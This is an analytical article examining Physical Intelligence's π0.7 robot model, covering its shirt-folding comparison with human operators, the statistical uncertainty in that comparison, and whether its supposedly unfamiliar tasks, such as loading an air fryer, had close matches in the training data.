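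Each operator made three attempts, with no practice beforehand. The shirt started flat on the table, and the time limit and scoring were the same as for π0.7. The team told the operators to aim for success.

An attempt could earn six points:

- The robot earned one point for each of the first two folds if both arms grasped the cloth and the folded edge ended up within 5 inches (about 13 centimetres) of the intended line.
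- It earned one point for the last fold, with the same tolerance, if the right arm completed it.
- It earned up to three points for the quality of the finished fold, judged against a chart.

Only the full six points counted as a success. The tolerance for each fold was loose, but a shirt with all three folds and a quality score of 2 still failed. The rules fixed the order of the folds and which arms to use, so the operators and π0.7 could choose little besides how to grasp the shirt. The task was also easier than the company's usual laundry test because the shirt started flat. In the usual test, the robot takes a garment out of a basket and stacks it after folding it.

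| | Operators | π0.7 with subgoal images |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Success rate | 80.6% | 80% |
| Average points in a failed attempt (calculated) | 3.2 of 6 | 1.7 of 6 |

The last row follows from the other two. A success always earns 100%, so if $s$ is the success rate and $p$ the average task progress, a failed attempt earns an average of

$$f = \frac{p - s}{1 - s}$$

π0.7's failed attempts averaged (85.6 − 80) / 20 = 28% of the available points, or 1.7 points. The operators' failed attempts averaged 53%, or 3.2 points, which is about the score for completing all three folds with a very poor finish. π0.7 evidently failed earlier or more badly than the operators, although the comparison rests on only a handful of failures.

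### Does π0.7 match the operators?

The announcement says π0.7's success rate "matches" that of the operators. The two rates are almost identical, but the study is too small to show that the model and the operators are almost equally able. With 24 successes in 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 63% to 90%.

The paper reports 30 attempts for the operators but doesn't give a number for π0.7. If all scores are whole points, π0.7's 80% success and 85.6% task progress could come from 15 or 30 attempts, but not from 10, 20 or 25. With 15 attempts, the interval would widen to about 55 to 93%.

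The operators' figures don't quite fit 30 attempts either, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. They do fit 31 attempts, since 25 successes would be 80.6% and 169 of the 186 available points would be 90.9%. Perhaps the team counted an extra attempt. That would hardly change the result, but the mismatch suggests that the description of the study isn't exact.

Even with 30 attempts on each side, the true success rates could plausibly differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The team would need roughly 290 attempts per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%. The operators' results are also less certain than results from the same number of independent attempts, because three attempts by the same person tend to be similar.

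π0.7 was about five points behind the operators on task progress. A caption in the paper says that it matches them, but "close to" would be more accurate.

The operators may have had a small advantage too. By the third attempt, a person had already folded two shirts with the UR5e, whereas π0.7 doesn't learn between attempts. Comparing only the first attempts would be fairest, but Ai and colleagues don't report those results.

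A bigger limitation is that the operators were new to folding shirts with the UR5e. Ai and colleagues call the study the "strongest possible baseline", but people who had spent a week practising the task on that robot would be a stronger one. The study supports the claim that π0.7 did about as well as skilled people on their first few tries at an awkward robot, but not that it is as good as a practised operator. A person folding the shirt by hand would find the task trivial.

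### What made the transfer possible?

π0.7's lead could come from its data, memory or prompts, as in the other comparisons with older models. Subgoal images are the only ingredient the team switched on and off in the folding tests, and they significantly improved the results.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the world model draws visual analogies between the robots. Its pictures show grasps and arrangements of cloth that would suit the UR5e, and π0.7 uses them as guidance. Folding data from any robot can show what a half-folded shirt looks like, and data from any task on the UR5e can show how to move its gripper to a pictured position. But π0.7 also folded shirts without the pictures, so they can't be the whole explanation.

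The effect of the episode labels on transfer is unknown, because the team didn't test the version trained without metadata on these tasks. The speed label is a particular problem because the UR5e runs at fewer steps per second than the small robot. If the team took the label from the small robot's recordings without converting it, a label that meant a one-minute fold on the small robot would have meant a fold of two and a half minutes on the UR5e.

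The team also did not train a version of π0.7 on fewer robots. Kareer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on transfer from people to robots, and found that human video helped only after the model had trained on enough varied robot data. Transfer between robots may also depend on having enough varied robot data. The team could test this by keeping the UR5e and small-robot data, removing the rest, retraining the model, and repeating the folding test.

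Other research suggests that the format of the actions also matters. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of an ARX robot on four tasks for which it had no demonstrations, although related behaviour had been recorded on another robot. The model succeeded in 55.0% of attempts when all robots shared one action format based on gripper positions. A version that listed each robot's numbers and filled the gaps with zeros succeeded in 7.5%, and one that kept a consistent order but lacked the shared gripper format succeeded in 12.5%.

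That is hard to reconcile with the company's finding that joint control and gripper control transferred about equally well in π0.5 and π0.6. Part of the explanation may be that the small robot and the UR5e both have six joints per arm, so the same position in the action list usually controls a similar joint. If the arms had different numbers of joints, the same position could control an elbow on one robot and a wrist on another. This doesn't explain the 12.5% result, though, and π0.7 might need gripper control for robots that differ more.

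Skills recorded as gripper positions can transfer between arms with almost no loss in success rate when the tasks are simple enough. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained on recordings from a six-joint UR3 arm and then run on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. The average success rate over six tasks was 63.9% on the original arm and 62.2% on the new one. The model received no images from external cameras in this experiment, which probably helped, because such images would have shown an unfamiliar arm.

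### How far the result might extend

π0.7's folding tests used a single target robot, and results can vary greatly from one target to another. *SkelWAM* (2026) reports tests of a world action model on ten robots without training examples from them. It succeeded in 43.3% of 1,000 attempts, with a 95% interval of 40.3 to 46.4%, which is far narrower than anything 30 attempts can give. But its success rate ranged from 19% to 62% among arms with seven joints alone, and on the UR5e it was only 13%. The kind of task mattered as well. The model succeeded in about 61% of attempts when the objects or their positions changed, and in 15 to 18% when the goal changed or the task was long.

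These figures aren't comparable with π0.7's 80%, because π0.7 had already trained on the UR5e and *SkelWAM*'s model had not. But they suggest that a company shouldn't expect π0.7 to fold as well on an arm that isn't in its training data.

Physical Intelligence doesn't ask its customers to rely on such transfer. When it opened its API in October 2026, it described a common process for improving performance, in which developers record demonstrations, fine-tune a model on them and use its failures on the robot to decide what to record next. One of its partners' machines, a wheel loader that fills dump trucks, differs far more from the small folding robot than a UR5e does. For robots like that, it may be more useful to know how many recordings a model saves, which the folding test doesn't measure. The team could measure this by fine-tuning π0.7 on increasing numbers of UR5e folding demonstrations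 and comparing it with a model that had never trained on folding.

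## Were the unfamiliar tasks really absent from the training data?

Physical Intelligence didn't set out to record the unfamiliar tasks, but its dataset is so large that its researchers can't rule out similar recordings, and they did find some for the air fryer task.

### What "new" can mean

A task can be new in a weak sense or a strong one, and the air fryer task qualifies only in the weakest.

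| What "new" could mean | Does loading the air fryer qualify? |
|---|---|
| Nobody deliberately recorded the task | Yes, according to the company |
| No recording in the data closely resembles the task | Disputed |
| The data lacks even the separate movements | No |

In the paper's closing discussion, Ai and colleagues claim only that they didn't deliberately collect data for these tasks. They add that related skills may well be in the data under a different label, or as an incidental part of another task. They use stronger wording in the section on coaching, where they call the environment and task "entirely unseen". The company's announcement also refers to tasks "never seen in its training data".

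The dispute is over whether the training data contained something close to the whole task. Nobody claims that the individual movements were new, since compositional generalization requires familiar parts to combine, such as pulling a handle.

It is easier to check whether the training data included UR5e shirt folding than whether it included air fryers. The company knows which tasks its staff recorded with its UR5e arms, but an air fryer could appear in any kitchen recording. The team kept earlier models' attempts at the test tasks out of the training data, which removes one possible source of examples.

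### The air fryer recordings

In their announcement, Ai and colleagues describe trying to find out where π0.7 had learned what an air fryer is. After a long search, they found two episodes from a home in which, they write, a robot closes an air fryer. One is labeled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". The other's label is about putting the basket on the leftmost side of the counter, which doesn't seem to describe closing an air fryer. They also found data from the open-source DROID dataset, recorded with a Franka robot arm.

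TechCrunch's article, republished by Business Ghana, gives a different count of only two relevant episodes in all. In one, a robot pushes an air fryer closed. In the other, from an open-source dataset, a robot puts a plastic bottle inside an air fryer. The announcement doesn't give the number of DROID episodes, and the paper gives no count.

The content of these recordings matters more than their number. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the arm in the DROID clip opens the air fryer's drawer and puts the bottle in, which is very close to the sweet potato task. The table compares the four scored steps of π0.7's test with the closest recordings.

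| Scored step | Closest recording | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | DROID clip, the arm opens the drawer | Robot and kitchen |
| Pick up the sweet potato | Many recordings of robots picking up food | Possibly the object |
| Put it inside | DROID clip, the arm puts a bottle in | Robot, kitchen and object |
| Close the air fryer | The company's own episode, a robot pushes the basket in | Robot and kitchen |

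So every step had a close counterpart, and one clip showed the opening and loading in the right order.

Ai and colleagues reply that the episodes look "quite different" from what their mobile robot does in the test. They have a point about the movements, since a Franka is a single arm with seven joints and the mobile robot has two arms with six joints each, so π0.7 couldn't have succeeded by replaying the clip. But if π0.7 learned the task from the DROID clip, the test shows that it can transfer a known task to another robot, not that it can combine skills learned separately. The shirt folding is better evidence of transfer between robots.

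The robot's failure to finish the task without a coach counts against simple recall, because a model that had memorized the task should have done better. It succeeded with a coach, but the coach did much of the combining. The short tasks are a clearer test of what the model can work out by itself, because the robot did them from a single instruction.

### What a search can miss

An air fryer basket slides out like a drawer, and "open the drawer" is one of the training instructions shown in the announcement. A robot that has opened a drawer, put a spatula in and pushed it shut has practised, with other objects, the steps for loading an air fryer, but a search of the training data for air fryers would not find that episode.

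The announcement's list of closest episodes also includes only robot recordings. According to the paper, similar appliances appeared in the human data too, in different contexts. Kareer and colleagues found that human video mainly taught π0.5 which step to take and where to put things, and π0.7 had trouble with the order of steps when it used the air fryer on its own. The human video may therefore have contained little that closely matched this task, or π0.7 may have learned little from it.

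A search by label also depends on accurate labels. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes DROID as messy, with many inaccurate instructions. It also warns that DROID's contents are so hard to survey that researchers struggle to design a test guaranteed to be absent from the dataset.

The company has published results from a search of the training data only for the air fryer. It hasn't reported similar searches for the toaster oven, the French press or the desk fan.

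### The "remixing" argument

Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may succeed mainly by "remixing" skills and behaviours from other situations. They argue that such remixing is the essence of compositional generalization, and that it matters little in practice whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of known parts, because either way a user can prompt the robot instead of recording demonstrations.

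This is a good answer to someone who demands entirely new movements. It doesn't answer The Decoder's objection that the training data may have contained nearly the whole task, which would have left the model little to remix.

The difference affects how much data a robot needs. Suppose its data covers 20 containers it can open and 50 objects it can pick up. If it can combine these 70 skills freely, it can do 20 × 50 = 1,000 loading tasks. Otherwise, someone has to supply a recording that closely resembles each of the 1,000 tasks. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, described this kind of growth to TechCrunch, saying that once a model starts remixing skills, its capabilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". The paper does not measure how many unfamiliar tasks become possible as the data grows.

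### Testing for recall

One way to test for recall is to build a robot controller that can do nothing else. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, did this for LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations, each with the action chunk that followed. At run time, their program finds the stored moments most similar to the current one and averages their action chunks:

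$$\hat{a}(q) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, a_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d(q,i)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-d(q,j)/\lambda}}$$

Here $q$ is the current situation, $a_i$ is the action chunk stored with moment $i$, and $d(q,i)$ measures how much $q$ differs from moment $i$ in images, robot position, instruction, elapsed time and recent history. The sums run over the nearest moments (13 in the main version), with at most one from each demonstration. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the closest matches more weight. The program uses existing networks to compare images and text, but it isn't trained to control a robot.

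The researchers compared it with nine VLAs on the standard tasks and on 420 altered versions from LIBERO-Plus, which changes features such as the camera angle, the wording of the instructions or the layout.

| Method | Success, standard tasks | Success, altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up similar moments | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |

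The lookup beat seven of the nine VLAs on the altered tasks, so a high success rate on those tasks doesn't prove that a model can do more than reuse its demonstrations. The lookup did need many demonstrations, though. With only a tenth of them, its success rate on the standard tasks fell to 77.4%.

Physical Intelligence could run the same comparison on π0.7's short unfamiliar tasks. If a robot could wipe a pair of headphones using actions looked up in the training data, the task wouldn't show much generalization. If the lookup failed where π0.7 succeeded, recall of similar moments would be a poor explanation for π0.7's success. The comparison suits the air fryer test less well, because the DROID arm's joint commands would be useless on the mobile robot.

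Grachev and colleagues also found that the VLAs' action chunks were closer to a training chunk from the same task than new human demonstrations were. The company could check which recordings each of π0.7's chunks resembles without retraining the model. Consecutive chunks that all resembled one episode would suggest recall, while chunks that resembled several unrelated episodes would suggest recombination.

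A more direct experiment would be to remove the air fryer episodes, retrain the model and repeat the test. This seems feasible, since the company has trained at least a dozen versions of π0.7 for other comparisons. If the retrained model performed just as well, the episodes weren't necessary, although the drawers would still be in the data.

### Combinations known to be missing

With a small dataset, researchers can be sure which combinations are missing. Wilcox and colleagues generated 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks for one arm and 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks for two arms. They fine-tuned each robot model on one of these sets and tested it on new combinations of steps from the training tasks, such as familiar movements with a new pairing of objects, or two pick-and-place jobs in a row. Every scene offered several possible goals, so the images alone didn't show which task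 to do.

| Model | One arm, training tasks | One arm, new combinations | Two arms, training tasks | Two arms, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.8% | 46.7% | 68.7% | 37.5% |
| π0 | 43.1% | 27.5% | 45.9% | 18.4% |
| π0's design without earlier robot training | 30.7% | 17.7% | 43.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, no demonstrations | not tested | not tested | 41.2% | 34.7% |

The model without earlier robot training gives the clearest evidence of recombination. It learned all its robot movements from a known set of demonstrations that didn't include the test tasks, and it still succeeded in almost 18% of its attempts. The earlier training of π0 and π0.5 may have included similar combinations.

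Recombination was far from reliable, though. π0.5's success rate was lower on new combinations than on training tasks, by about a quarter with one arm and almost half with two. Some of this drop is probably because some of the new combinations are longer and therefore harder. In the one-arm tests, when π0.5 completed any task, it was the requested one 82% of the time on new combinations, compared with 88% on training tasks. The drop in these tests therefore came mostly from attempts in which the robot completed no task, rather than the wrong one.

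GPT-6.1-Sol is a general OpenAI model that moved the grippers by calling software tools. Its performance dropped much less on new combinations, perhaps because it had no demonstrations to depend on. It made 10 attempts per task, compared with 50 for the other models.

Peng and Lu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*. They write that standard training often makes VLAs overfit so severely that they fail even when a situation only requires a new combination of skills they were trained on. To address this, they generate artificial demonstrations of new combinations from existing demonstrations.

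None of these experiments included π0.7. They make the company's claim plausible, since related models do recombine skills to some extent, but they also show that a robot's success at an unfamiliar task does not prove recombination.

### Removing the most varied data

Ai and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of π0.7's generalization when they trained one version of the model without the most varied 20% of the robot data and another without a random 20%. On every short unfamiliar task they tried, the full model and the version trained without a random 20% both did significantly better than the version trained without the most varied data.

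This is good evidence that varied tasks help, and it fits the company's explanation that π0.7 builds new behaviour from many different skills. But we would expect the same result if the model were recalling similar episodes from training, because the most varied part of the data is also the most likely place to find rare episodes that happen to resemble a test task.

If only two episodes in the whole dataset resembled spinning a desk fan, removing a random 20% of episodes would have a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of deleting both. But if both were in the most varied 20%, removing that portion would delete them every time. So a model that depended entirely on close matches would also do much worse without the varied data.

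To tell the two explanations apart, the team would have to remove the close matches for each test task and keep the rest of the varied data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that large datasets are very hard to divide cleanly for this kind of study. The experiment also didn't include the air fryer or the other long kitchen tasks.

### Success on seen and unseen tasks

π0.7's success rates of 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or task-robot pairs are high for work that nobody recorded on purpose. The gap to the rates above 90% on many seen tasks doesn't measure how much novelty costs, however, because the seen and unseen tasks are different jobs. Pressing a plunger is easier than making espresso. The seen tasks also include several that specialist models had practised hundreds of times, which probably widens the gap. Ai and colleagues don't break the 60 to 80% range down by task or say whether it includes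 attempts with a coach.

A better measure would compare the model's success rate on a task before and after training on it. If π0.7 scoops rice successfully in 70% of attempts now, and in 95% after the team adds demonstrations, the missing data lowered its success rate by 25 percentage points. If the demonstrations barely helped, the task was probably hard for other reasons, or the training data already included something similar.

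### The researchers' surprise

The results surprised some of the company's own researchers. Ashwin Balakrishna told TechCrunch that he can usually guess what a model can do when he knows its data well. In the months before the release, he was "genuinely surprised" for the first time. He had bought a set of gears at random and asked the robot to rotate one, and it did.

If someone who knows the training data is surprised by what a model does, that is some evidence that the model has gone beyond the data, but the evidence is weaker when nobody knows all of the data any more. Lucy Xiaoyang Shi said in the same article that it is very hard to track down where the knowledge comes from, or to tell where the model will succeed or fail. Balakrishna may have been surprised because π0.7 combined skills in a new way, or because the data contained something he didn't know about. People are also more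 likely to tell a reporter about a success, such as the gears turning, than about a failure with some other object.

### Tests by outsiders

No outside group appears to have published a test of π0.7 between its release in April 2026 and early December. The company's team told TechCrunch that standardized benchmarks for robotics don't really exist, which makes it difficult for others to validate its claims. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* likewise argues that it is very hard to tell which robot models are better, and that robotics still has no equivalent of the chatbot arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

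Some shared tests exist. In *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and compare two robot models at a time without knowing which is which. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*, Spirit AI took first place on RoboArena with 1,924 points, two days after a model from Nvidia reached the top with 1,881. Nvidia also runs RoboLab, a simulated benchmark that ranks models in much the same order as RoboArena. RoboLab's entries include π0 and π0-FAST, two early models from Physical Intelligence.

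Outsiders can test those models because their weights, unlike π0.7's, are public. In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, the Penn PAL Lab describes running a version of π0-FAST in its own kitchen and asking the robot to do things like fold a newspaper. The lab found the model easy to set up and didn't need to tune it for the room.

The paid API doesn't fill this gap yet, because the examples that Physical Intelligence has published involve fine-tuned models. But a customer could use it to copy MESA's design on a real robot by recording two skills separately, fine-tuning a model on both and testing whether the robot can combine them. They still wouldn't know what the model had learned before they fine-tuned it. Building a test device with a latch or lid that no household appliance has would make a close match in the earlier data much less likely.
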